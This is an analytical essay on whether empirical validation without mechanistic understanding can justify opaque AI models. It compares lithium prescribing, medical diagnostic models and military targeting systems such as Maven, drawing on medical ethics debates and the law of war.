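# Prescribing drugs with unknown mechanisms as an analogy for using opaque targeting models

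## The drugs, diagnostic models and targeting models being compared

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century because patients who take it tend to have fewer episodes of mania and depression, though how it works remains uncertain. Some medical ethicists argue that if measured results can justify a treatment that nobody fully understands, they can also justify a diagnostic program that nobody can explain. Armed forces now use programs of the same general type to pick out vehicles, buildings and people for attack. Defenders of this use could make the same argument, but whether it holds depends on how closely targeting resembles prescribing and diagnosis.

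A *mechanism* is the chain of causes by which a drug has its effect or a model reaches its output. An *opaque model*, or black box, is a trained model whose inputs and outputs people can observe without being able to follow how it gets from one to the other. *Empirical validation* means using measured results to show that something does a stated task well enough, without explaining how it does it. A *targeting model* is a machine-learning model that detects, classifies or nominates people or objects for attack, whether or not a human approves each strike.

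### Three cases

| | Lithium | Scan-reading model | Targeting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A dose, chosen from the diagnosis and blood tests | A scan, such as a mammogram | Drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals |
| What comes out | A steadier mood, over days or weeks | A score, or a mark on part of the image | A labelled box around an object, or a list of proposed targets |
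| Who acts | The psychiatrist who prescribes and the patient who takes the tablets | The radiologist, who calls the patient back or does not | The operator and commander; in some weapons, the software |
| What an error does | The illness continues, or the drug poisons the patient | A cancer goes untreated, or a healthy person has needless tests | An enemy weapon survives, or civilians die |

Lithium differs from the two models in this table because it acts on the body directly. The models only supply information, and any good or harm comes from what somebody does with it. So "it works" means that patients who took the drug did better than similar patients who did not, when said of lithium. A model is usually said to work if its labels matched the right answers, which does not by itself show that anyone was better off.

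Lithium's effective dose is close to its toxic dose, so doctors measure the level in the patient's blood and adjust or stop the prescription. Radiologists can also correct a false alarm, because a flag on a mammogram leads to further imaging and perhaps a biopsy (removing a little tissue for examination) before anyone operates. A missed cancer is harder to correct, since nobody is looking for it until the next screening or the first symptoms.

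The commander's model in this comparison is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir supplies to the US military. It draws on radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications, according to a Pentagon official cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding it 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer-vision models search the video and satellite feeds for objects, and each potential target appears in a yellow box on the operator's screen. Human analysts review and validate the labels. An operator can then use the same program to select a target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result.

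Maven also contains other kinds of model. One algorithm ranks the forces that could carry out a strike. Large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help to draft courses of action. The comparison with the radiologist fits the object detectors best, because somebody could in principle check a label such as "vehicle" or "launcher", whereas a proposed course of action has no single right answer.

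Targeting errors can begin outside the model. On 28 February 2026 a missile strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information. Pentagon investigators later pointed to flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI, according to US media reports relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The site had been listed for years as a military facility. An analyst noticed in 2019 that its use had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated entries, while Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible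 for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. An attack can therefore be a disaster even when a detector correctly identifies what an image contains, such as a walled compound.

### How engineers train a model and testers score it

Suppose engineers want a model that detects breast cancer. They collect, say, 100,000 mammograms and label each one "cancer" or "no cancer" based on biopsies or years of follow-up. These independently established labels are the *ground truth*. The engineers set aside 20,000 of the scans and train the model on the rest.

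The model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out at random. The formula turns the brightness of every pixel in a scan into a single score between 0 and 1. A training program measures the error between the score and the scan's label, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce it. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly and moves on to more scans. After many passes through the training set, the scores are mostly high for cancers and mostly low for healthy breasts, even though nobody has programmed in a description of a tumour.

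A model with millions of adjustable numbers can memorise its training examples, so testers freeze the weights, run the model on *held-out* scans that weren't used in training, and compare its output with the ground truth. They also choose a threshold, the score above which a scan is flagged. A lower threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms.

Engineers can build a vehicle detector in the same way, from drone or satellite frames on which people have drawn and labelled boxes. One difference is that a biopsy can check the radiologist's opinion against the tissue, whereas the label on a drone frame is often another person's reading of the same picture. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that the quality, availability and biases of data can lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes in military systems. A held-out test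 does not catch a mistake that runs through all the labels, because the test set contains it too.

Four measures describe the results, and an example with invented numbers shows how they are related. Of 1,000 women screened, 10 have cancer, and the model flags 108 scans.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

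*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 891 of 990, or 90%. The *base rate* is the share of true cases in the population examined, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 9 of 108, or about 8%.

So a model that is right about 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy is wrong about eleven of every twelve women it flags. There is no trick in this. Healthy women outnumber the sick by 99 to 1, and a tenth of a very large group is bigger than nine-tenths of a very small one. In general,

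PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

The base rate is a property of the population, so a model with the same sensitivity and specificity will have a lower positive predictive value where true cases are rarer and a higher one where they are more common. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead badly. The model in the example is 90% accurate, but a program that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate while missing every cancer.

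A positive predictive value of 8% may be quite tolerable for a screening clinic, since a flag only leads to another test. For a targeting model, this value is the share of marked targets that really are targets, and it is the figure that matters most to the people it marks. CSIS states that Maven speeds up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but it gives performance figures only for speed, staffing and numbers of targets, with no error rate.

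### Why the makers cannot read the model

The engineers who trained the network can print out every weight and repeat every multiplication, but they cannot translate the arithmetic into reasons. No single weight stands for "irregular edge" or "gun barrel". Each pixel's influence spreads through many layers and mixes with that of all the others. Training the network again from a different random start can produce quite different weights with similar test scores. Software can highlight the regions of an image that most affected a score, and researchers have identified what some internal parts of networks respond to. For a large network, these partial explanations are not yet enough to explain why it flagged one truck and ignored another.

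People call a model a "black box" for three different reasons, which Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, separates in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). Somebody may be concealing how the model works, its users may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or the model may process information differently from the way people do. He expects military systems to have all three problems and thinks the third is the most serious.

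These kinds of opacity have different remedies. A security clearance can give a weapons reviewer access to secret information, and a training course can teach an operator what a confidence score means, but neither helps with a network that its own designers cannot interpret. The comparison with lithium concerns only this last kind of opacity, because lithium's composition is public and psychiatrists are trained to prescribe it, but scientists do not fully understand how it works. The comparison does not justify an army withholding a model's test results from the people who must approve it, since doctors can read the lithium trials.

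The likeness is imperfect even here, because researchers studying lithium lack observations of what happens in a living brain, while those studying a neural network have every number but no way to make sense of them.

### The legal rules

A radiologist must follow medical law and professional standards, while a commander must follow the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. Three of its rules apply directly to choosing targets. The Red Cross's *Principles and rules of international humanitarian law* (ICRC, 2020) summarizes them.

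- *Distinction*: attackers must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at military objectives.
- *Proportionality*: nobody may launch an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- *Precautions in attack*: attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, and must take all feasible steps to avoid or at least minimise harm to them.

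The rule on precautions requires only what is feasible, while the ICRC describes the other two rules as absolute. All three appear in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol. Proportionality and precautions also bind states as customary law, based on the evidence of state practice that Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) gather in *Proportionality in Attack* and its companion chapter, *Precautions in Attack*. Under the Protocol, an attacker must treat a person of uncertain status as a civilian and, when in doubt, presume that a school or a house is not in military use. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances, a check called the *weapons review*.

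A detector can label an object in an image as a truck, but the label does not determine whether the truck is a military objective. Under the Protocol, that depends on the truck's contribution to military action and on the advantage that destroying it would bring at that moment.

### Advising a human and triggering a weapon

An advisory model gives its output to a person who decides whether to attack, while a triggering model's output starts the attack without a further human decision. Maven's detectors are advisory, as is the Gospel, an Israeli system that nominates targets in Gaza. Sullivan notes that Israeli officials credited the Gospel with raising the number of targets identified from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. He contrasts the Gospel with small drones in Ukraine that use AI tracking to lock onto a target and deliver the explosive.

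The protection that the human adviser's role gives depends on what the human has time to do. A radiologist can look at the same scan as the model and form her own opinion. An operator can also look inside a yellow box, if there is time. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer as saying that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. That averages about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a given target, since many teams work at once and planners may have prepared some of the list long before. Staffing figures are better evidence. CSIS reports that in US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Critics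 at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that such targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If a person approves each flag without time to examine it, the model is formally an adviser but comes very close to triggering the strike itself, and avoiding mistakes then depends on the model's tested performance.

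If good test results are enough for the psychiatrist and the radiologist, are they enough for the commander?

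## The medical argument for relying on tested results without explanation

Medical ethicists disagree about whether good test results are enough even for the radiologist. In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known argument that they can be. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers on the subject in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) and found that writers kept returning to two opposed figures, London and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi would add explicability to the four usual principles of medical ethics (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice) when doctors use AI.

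London argues against the old and common expectation that a doctor, or any program that advises one, should be able to explain why a treatment will work, as a structural engineer can explain why a bridge will carry its load. Engineers know most of the relevant causes and can calculate their effects, but London says medicine has never been much like that. He borrows a comparison from Aristotle, who noticed that people with experience but no theory often do better than people who have only theory. Somebody who knows only that chicken keeps people healthy will feed a household better than somebody who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean.

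### The steps of the argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still do not know for certain why lithium works.
2. Tested results are often sounder than the theories meant to explain them.
3. Doctors' own judgement is opaque, to their colleagues and often to themselves.
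4. A less accurate tool harms patients, by missing disease or by sending healthy people for needless tests.
5. So where knowledge of causes is poor, careful testing can justify the use of an opaque model, and a general rule that medical AI must be explainable is unfounded and may cost lives.

London supports the second premise with two treatments that rested on plausible but wrong theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more than the tumour, because they believed that taking out as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this was false. Oncologists gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow, based on a theory of how the drugs acted that also turned out to be wrong. Patients suffered from both treatments. London adds that about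 nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail.

These cases support testing more than they support doing without explanations. In each one, doctors had a wrong explanation and trials exposed it. None of the trials compared having a correct explanation with having none. The trials also measured what happened to patients, which a held-out test does not. Anyone persuaded by the history of mastectomy therefore has reason to want a trial of a scan-reading model, and not only a good test score.

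Doctors often treat patients who differ from the people in trials, for example because they are older or have several illnesses at once. A doctor adjusts for this, but she may be unable to say what she based her decision on, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. London describes her as relying on associations stored in the neural network in her head.

Suppose 1,000 women in a screening programme have breast cancer. An opaque model flags 900 of them, and a simpler model, whose workings a doctor can follow, flags 850. Choosing the simpler model leaves 50 more cancers unflagged. London writes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something else in return.

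This argument assumes that the simpler model is less accurate. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She argues that simpler models can match deep networks where the data consist of naturally meaningful items, as medical records often do. For images, where deep networks usually lead, she points to several studies in which researchers made the networks easier to interpret without losing much accuracy. Where an interpretable model is as accurate as an opaque one, using it sacrifices no patients, and London's charge of prejudice no longer applies.

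### The pneumonia model that ranked asthmatics as low risk

Critics of opaque models often cite a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015. A neural network was more accurate than the alternatives at predicting which pneumonia patients would die, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than patients in general. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the network's scores to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that was keeping these patients alive. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate but transparent model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma.

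London thinks that the critics have misdiagnosed the problem. The network estimated

P(death | asthma, usual care),

and its estimate was right, because asthmatic patients who received the usual care did die less often. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs a different quantity,

P(death | asthma, no admission),

which the data could not supply. Nor does correcting one weight by hand solve the problem, since every patient's outcome depended partly on treatment that the records left out. With fuller records, London says, even a simple program would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. His lesson is that people should work out which decision a data set can support, test the model on that decision and use it for nothing else.

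That seems right about where the fault lay, but it does not explain how anyone would notice it. A held-out test would not have revealed it, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had also gone to intensive care. A trial in which doctors used the score to send patients home might have revealed it through patients' deaths. A doctor who can see that a model treats asthma as protective can object before it harms anyone. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) report in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* that developers discard the vast majority of models before the testing phase, after explanation techniques have shown them to be clinically implausible. On this view, explanation helps developers decide which models to put through a trial.

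### The conditions that London attaches

London does not conclude that doctors may use any opaque model with a good score. He wants four safeguards.

- **A validated task.** Regulators should limit each model to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they list the conditions that a drug may treat, and should discourage other likely uses.
- **Several data sets.** Developers should test the model on data that reflect the variety of real settings, and look for the conditions in which its performance breaks down.
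- **Prospective trials against standard care.** Before hospitals adopt the model, researchers should follow patients forward in time and compare results with and without it, using outcomes that matter clinically. If doctors already do the same task, the researchers should measure their accuracy too.
- **Continuing audit.** Hospitals should keep checking the model after adoption, because patients and medical practice change.

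A model that nobody can explain needs more testing, because tests have to show what an explanation would otherwise let people predict. An engineer with a good theory can calculate whether a design will stand up on a site where nobody has built before. But someone who knows that chicken is healthy, and not why, has no grounds for recommending turkey. Similarly, a hospital that doesn't know why a model works has little basis for expecting it to work on a new scanner, and has to test it there.

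So if a model has passed these tests, and its users apply it only to the task on which it passed, its opacity alone is no reason to reject it. The success of lithium is not a substitute for any of these tests. The argument could be sound even if most medical AI products did not meet London's conditions.

London's first premise also limits his argument to fields in which people know little about the underlying causes. He accepts that explanations can establish reliability in fields such as structural engineering. Lithium fits this condition well, but a vehicle detector fits it less well because people know what distinguishes a missile launcher from a lorry and only lack an understanding of how the network arrives at the label.

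### Whether the model resembles the drug or the prescriber

Berman Chan, a philosopher at Lanzhou University, argued in 2023 that doctors should not normally rely on opaque models, and he treated the lithium comparison as the best objection to his view. He replied that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she is giving it to this patient, even though she does not know how it works. She knows the patient's symptoms, and she can look up who took part in the trials and how many of them improved. If people of her patient's age or ethnic group hardly appeared in the trials, she may decide against the drug. But when she passes on an opaque model's recommendation, she does not know which facts about the patient produced it.

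Bjerring and Busch draw a similar contrast in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. A doctor can answer at least some of a patient's questions about a drug of unknown mechanism by describing the trials. A network's output, however, may depend on hundreds of variables that make no sense together. Bjerring and Busch imagine a network that combines education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy. Even a complete list of the variables would not help the doctor explain the output.

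Blackman and Veerapen give the best answer on London's side, which is that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in a model's training data, just as she would compare him with the participants in a drug trial. Chan anticipates part of this answer and objects that knowing the ages in the data does not tell the clinician whether the model gave any weight to age. But a clinician prescribing lithium can also know the ages of the trial participants without knowing whether age alters the drug's action in the brain. Chan compares the clinician's reasons for choosing lithium with how the model reaches its output. It would be fairer to compare those reasons with her reasons for trusting the model, and she can state both if the developers have published good test data.

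Chan's reply works better when the model chooses the treatment. He describes a system that combines many trials with other research data and recommends a treatment that nobody has tested for the patient's illness. The doctor finds only studies of the treatment in other illnesses. If there were a relevant trial, she could use it to confirm the recommendation, and Chan would then allow her to use the model as a "co-pilot", as a writer uses a spellchecker. (His only other exception is for patients in dire straits, who have little to lose.) Without such a trial, she has only the model's general record to rely on, and the model has taken over her role in the lithium story.

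In the lithium example, people may not understand the drug or the judgement of the person who decides who gets it. The argument from lithium does not settle whether an opaque model resembles the drug or that person's judgement.

| | What people cannot fully explain | What testing can measure | What a colleague can learn about a single case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | How the drug steadies mood | How patients fare with and without it | The dose, the blood level and the patient's response |
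| The prescribing doctor | How she weighed the facts | Her patients' results, if anybody collects them | Her stated reasons, which may be incomplete or mistaken |
| An opaque diagnostic model | How the network turned a scan into a score | Agreement with the ground truth, or patients' outcomes in a trial | The scan, the score and the error rate on similar scans |

A diagnostic model sorts cases, so it is more like a doctor than a drug. Aspirin and lithium show that medicine accepts opaque treatments, but London needs his premise about doctors' judgement to show that it also accepts opaque ways of choosing among patients. The difference matters for targeting because the missile is the counterpart of the drug. Engineers understand missiles well, but nobody can follow how the target is selected.

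Defenders of opaque models accuse their critics of a double standard. Zerilli and colleagues, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, observe that people are often wrong about their own motives and reasoning, and hide this from themselves and others by inventing explanations afterwards. Defenders argue that patients who accept this from a consultant should accept it from a program. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) use the same charge to defend software that produces approximate explanations of an opaque model. They argue that human experts' explanations are also approximate and often biased, and medicine relies on them anyway.

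The charge is fair against anyone who insists on a complete account of how a decision was made, because no doctor can give one, but it is weaker against someone who wants to be able to challenge the decision. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* points out that people can talk to a doctor and question her decision. For example, a colleague might ask a radiologist whether she knew that the patient had had surgery on that breast, and she might look again and change her mind. This exchange can correct a mistake even if her account of her own thinking is partly inaccurate. A doctor can't question a network this way if it gives only a score, although she can still check the score against other evidence.

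Machines and doctors may also make different kinds of mistakes. In *Lost in digitalization*, Stier (2026) mentions image classifiers that mistook a squirrel for a sea lion and a dragonfly for a manhole cover. Even if a machine has the same error rate as a doctor, it is harder to supervise if it makes mistakes that no colleague would think to look for. But London points out that testers can measure a program's accuracy and improve it step by step far more easily than they can a doctor's.

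### What doctors do with the output

Hatherley and colleagues attack the step from accuracy to patients' health, because people do not treat a program's advice as they treat their own judgement. Some studies have found that experts reject an algorithm's output even after watching it perform well, particularly when it seems opaque to them. The made-up screening programme shows how this could reverse London's result. Suppose that radiologists act on 80% of the opaque model's correct flags and 95% of the simpler model's, and that they find no other cancers unaided. Then

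- opaque model: 900 × 0.80 = 720 cancers found
- simpler model: 850 × 0.95 ≈ 808 cancers found

and the less accurate model saves more women. Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban opaque models. They conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy could be a lethal prejudice too.

London can answer this objection because his prospective trials would measure patients' outcomes, including the effects of doctors ignoring or misusing the model. But the objection weakens a shorter version of his argument, which takes a high score on stored scans to show that patients will benefit.

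It also assumes that explanations help doctors use a model better, but the evidence is mixed. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who saw maps of the image regions that had most influenced the model were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its output, and they were better at overruling it when it was wrong. But the same paper cites work in which explanations made people more likely to defer to a program, and in which empty explanations produced as much trust as real ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts, and some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Explanations therefore need testing with a system's users before anyone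 assumes that they make it safer.

Cinà and colleagues think that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of control, in which clinicians merely carry out whatever has proved effective and can no longer oversee it. In their view, the comparison with drugs is misguided because medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate a radiography machine, since it can fail in ways that somebody has to control. They argue that AI needs similar supervision because it may treat some groups of patients unfairly, rely on accidental patterns in the data or become unreliable when the data change. They consider the choice between trials and explanations a false one and want both. They note that trials are slow and expensive, and often leave out the kinds of patients doctors see in practice.

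The radiography example supports a more modest demand than the one Cinà and colleagues base on it. An operator needs to know when the machine is likely to produce a bad picture, and testers can learn much of this about an opaque model by trying it in varied conditions, as London asks. They cannot find failures they never thought to look for. Explanations might reveal some of those, but they are least reliable for images. Cinà and colleagues concede that when software highlights part of a scan, nobody can be sure the network has recognised what the doctor sees there. They expect explanation to work better with patient records, where an entry such as blood glucose has a plain meaning. This suggests that explanations will be less reliable for object detectors, which work on images.

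### Reliability as a reason to believe and as a reason to act

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends the use of opaque models without relying, as London does, on how little medicine knows. It starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can describe the process. A woman with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a cup on the table, even if she knows nothing about the optic nerve. Durán and Jongsma extend this theory to software and call the result *computational reliabilism*. In their view, transparency is not always necessary, because a doctor may believe a model's result if there is good evidence that the model is reliable. Such evidence, which they call reliability indicators, can include validation tests, a record of past successes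 and failures, and expert judgement.

This defence assumes nothing about medicine, so it could apply to any field in which people can establish reliability. It also faces what philosophers call the generality problem, which is that a process can be reliable over one range of cases and unreliable over a narrower one. For example, a model that reads 900 of 1,000 scans correctly might be right about 855 of the 900 scans from ordinary machines but only 45 of the 100 from an older type. A doctor with the older machine might rely on the overall figure of 90%, but the model would be right about only 45% of her scans, which is worse than tossing a coin. Computational reliabilism justifies her belief only if somebody has measured the model's reliability for cases like hers. London's demand for a validated task and varied data amounts to the same requirement.

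Stier argues that experience can show that a system has worked for a population of patients, but whether it will work for a particular patient remains conjecture. He considers this gap hazardous when nobody understands the algorithm. The same gap exists for lithium, but doctors narrow it by monitoring the patient's mood and blood lithium level and adjusting the dose, which they can do without knowing how the drug works. Monitoring could also protect a patient whose doctor used an opaque model, provided that somebody finds out in time whether the output was right.

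Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result, and that doctors must still deliberate even when a belief is justified. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of their case compelling but challenged them on the difference between being justified in believing something and being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma later wrote in *Response to our reviewers* that the two concerns the commentaries most shared were whether reliabilism can serve as an alternative to transparency and its status as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

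Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names two competing positions. On the *Validation View*, a clinician may use an opaque output if the system has passed the established safety and reliability standards for drugs and devices. On the *Explanation View*, she must also have an explanation of why the system produced that output. Holm grants that validation may be enough to justify her in thinking that the output is correct, but he argues that it is often not enough when doctor and patient decide together. In his example, taken from Bjerring and Busch, a model ranks treatments for breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. The patient would much prefer hormone treatment and wants to know why the model ranked it so much lower. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each option but cannot answer that question, which may be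 the one that matters most to her. Holm adds that no output, however accurate, can determine the choice by itself, because the choice also depends on what the patient values.

Other writers think this asks too much of the consultation. *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, an editorial, summarises the view of Pierce and colleagues that accuracy is enough for everyday clinical decisions, and that the best reason for wanting causal explanations is to improve the care of future patients. Blackman and Veerapen compare an unexplained output to a diagnosis of idiopathic disease, a disease of unknown cause. Patients can give informed consent to treatment for such a disease if they understand the likely benefits and harms. The comparison works for consent to a single treatment, but it is less convincing for Holm's patient, who has to choose between several treatments and cannot learn why the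 model recommends one of them.

The need for reasons may be greater when a model allocates something than when it gives advice. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, warn that using opaque systems to decide who gets access to health care raises questions of procedural justice and respect for persons. A patient who loses her place in a queue may reasonably want to know why, even if the system is right about most people.

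### How writers used the comparison in 2025 and 2026

The comparison with drugs remained common after these exchanges. *The Latent Space Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on machine learning for medical data, lists general anaesthesia, electroconvulsive therapy, the diabetes drug metformin and deep brain stimulation as effective treatments whose mechanisms are only partly understood. None of these is a method of diagnosis, but the paper argues that they suggest empirical validation can justify clinical use. It also warns that AI complicates simple historical analogies.

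Stier calls this the "proof is in the pudding" argument. He objects that a drug's mechanism stays the same, whereas an *adaptive* system keeps learning after approval and may no longer match the version that was tested. This is a strong objection to adaptive systems but a much weaker one to *locked* systems, whose developers freeze the weights before release. Stier replies that even a locked system may draw on new kinds of data, though he admits that developers could keep the data sources constant too. Hospitals can address much of his concern by approving one version at a time and retesting after each change.

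Lack and colleagues used London's argument against a newer kind of explanation, the chain of thought that many language models write before they answer. These apparent reasoning steps can improve the answer, but they may not describe the computation that produced it. Lack and colleagues argue that good evidence for using such a system, as for a drug, comes from well-designed clinical studies, and that developers should be discouraged from having models give users reasons for their outputs. A doctor who reads fluent reasons may think she understands the tool and pay less attention to the evidence about her patient. Lack and colleagues add that a faithful explanation of a wrong answer does not ensure that anyone will reject the answer.

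Blackman and Veerapen reviewed six years of papers and found neither a consensus nor a trend. They side with London in defending opaque tools that support a clinician's decision, where the clinician weighs the output against other evidence. They complain that many of his opponents write as if an unexplained tool must be making the decision alone. For systems that do decide alone, they think the literature gives compelling reasons against using black boxes.

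## What prescribers know about lithium and anaesthetics

Writers on both sides of this debate tend to describe lithium as a drug that doctors prescribe without knowing how it works. That is true in one sense, but a person who calls a drug's mechanism unknown might mean that nobody knows:

- the molecular cause of its effect, meaning which change in a patient's cells makes her better
- how her body absorbs the drug, spreads it around and gets rid of it (its *pharmacokinetics*)
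- how benefit and harm vary with the dose
- which patients should not take it.

How lithium works at the molecular level is still uncertain after 75 years of research. Doctors know a great deal else about the drug, and they learned some of it from patients' deaths.

### How lithium became safe to prescribe

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium had calmed about a dozen patients with mania. His idea came from a theory about mania and uric acid that turned out to be false. He had also injected rodents with lithium and taken their stillness for sedation, although the injections cause painful ulcers, which would make any animal quiet. In *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, Belmaker (2025) calls the discovery a "comedy of errors". Cade later banned lithium from his hospital.

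Cardiologists, meanwhile, were recommending lithium chloride, which tastes salty, to heart patients who had to give up table salt. Many of these patients died of lithium poisoning. Doctors had no easy way to measure lithium in the blood until the introduction of the flame spectrometer, which identifies elements by the light they give off in a flame. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou then found in dogs that lithium was safe if the blood level stayed within a certain range, and he began to test it in patients. *Lithium Therapeutic Functions* dates his first clinical study to 1954. Like the cardiologists, Schou did not know how lithium affected the brain, but he could measure the level in each patient's blood.

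The evidence that lithium works is sound, though it has more weaknesses than the drug's use as a stock example suggests. Critics such as the psychiatrist Barry Blackwell found Schou's methods unconvincing and delayed the drug's use in Britain and the United States. Belmaker points out that the trials of the 1960s and 1970s were smaller and less well blinded than modern ones, and that in one later 12-month trial lithium did no better than placebo on most measures. He still treats its superiority to placebo as settled, but disputes whether it is better than newer drugs.

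### What the lithium label contains

The US label for lithium, the Food and Drug Administration's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2018 revision), has one sentence on the drug's mechanism, which it describes as unknown. Far more of the label covers dosing, monitoring and risks.

The gut absorbs lithium completely, the body does not break it down, and the kidneys remove half of it in roughly 18 to 36 hours. These figures show why one blood test is not enough. After three days (72 hours) of regular doses, the patient's level has reached between

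1 − ½^(72/36) = 75% and 1 − ½^(72/18) ≈ 94%

of the level at which it will settle. FDA therefore asks for a test after three days, twelve hours after the last dose, and for regular tests until the patient is stable.

Doctors treating mania aim for 0.8 to 1.2 milliequivalents of lithium per litre of serum. Toxic levels begin at 1.5, only a quarter above the top of that range. Above 3, patients may have seizures, fall into a coma and suffer irreversible brain damage. Some people, especially older ones, show signs of poisoning at levels that others tolerate, so the FDA warns doctors not to rely on the blood level alone.

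Doctors can also explain some of the danger. A patient who loses sodium through heavy sweating, diarrhoea or certain diuretics clears lithium more slowly, so the level in her blood rises. The heart patients who used lithium as a salt substitute were cutting down on sodium, which made them especially likely to accumulate lithium. A psychiatrist can therefore foresee trouble in a heatwave, or when another doctor prescribes a diuretic, without waiting for a trial of lithium in those conditions. Doctors who prescribe lithium rely partly on explanation as well as results, because they understand how the drug enters and leaves the body, even though they don't know how it steadies mood once it reaches the brain.

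Before prescribing lithium, the doctor checks the patient's kidneys, thyroid and blood salts, asks about other medicines and considers whether the patient might be pregnant. The doctor repeats the thyroid test after three months and then every six to twelve months, and keeps checking the kidneys and blood calcium, because long-term use can harm the kidneys and the glands that control calcium. The FDA advises against lithium for patients with severe kidney impairment or Brugada syndrome, a heart-rhythm disorder that can cause sudden death. However, lithium trials included too few people over 65 to show whether they respond differently from younger patients.

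### The search for lithium's mechanism in 2025 and 2026

The argument is not out of date, because lithium's mechanism is still unknown. According to Belmaker, each generation of researchers found that lithium affected whatever they were studying at the time: neurotransmitters in the 1960s, receptors in the 1970s, signalling inside cells in the 1980s and gene activity in the 1990s. None of these findings has led to a better drug or an agreed explanation.

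Two theories have attracted the most attention. One is that lithium calms overactive nerve cells by blocking an enzyme that recycles inositol, a substance the cells use for signalling. If so, other drugs that block the enzyme should act like lithium, but in 2020 Belmaker's laboratory reported that one of them, ebselen, did not reproduce lithium's effects in key behavioural tests on animals. The other theory is that lithium works by inhibiting GSK-3, an enzyme involved in many processes in the cell. Lithium inhibits it directly at about 2.1 millimoles per litre (2.1 mEq/L), which is well into the toxic range, and Belmaker asks whether this inhibition explains lithium's benefit or the poisoning.

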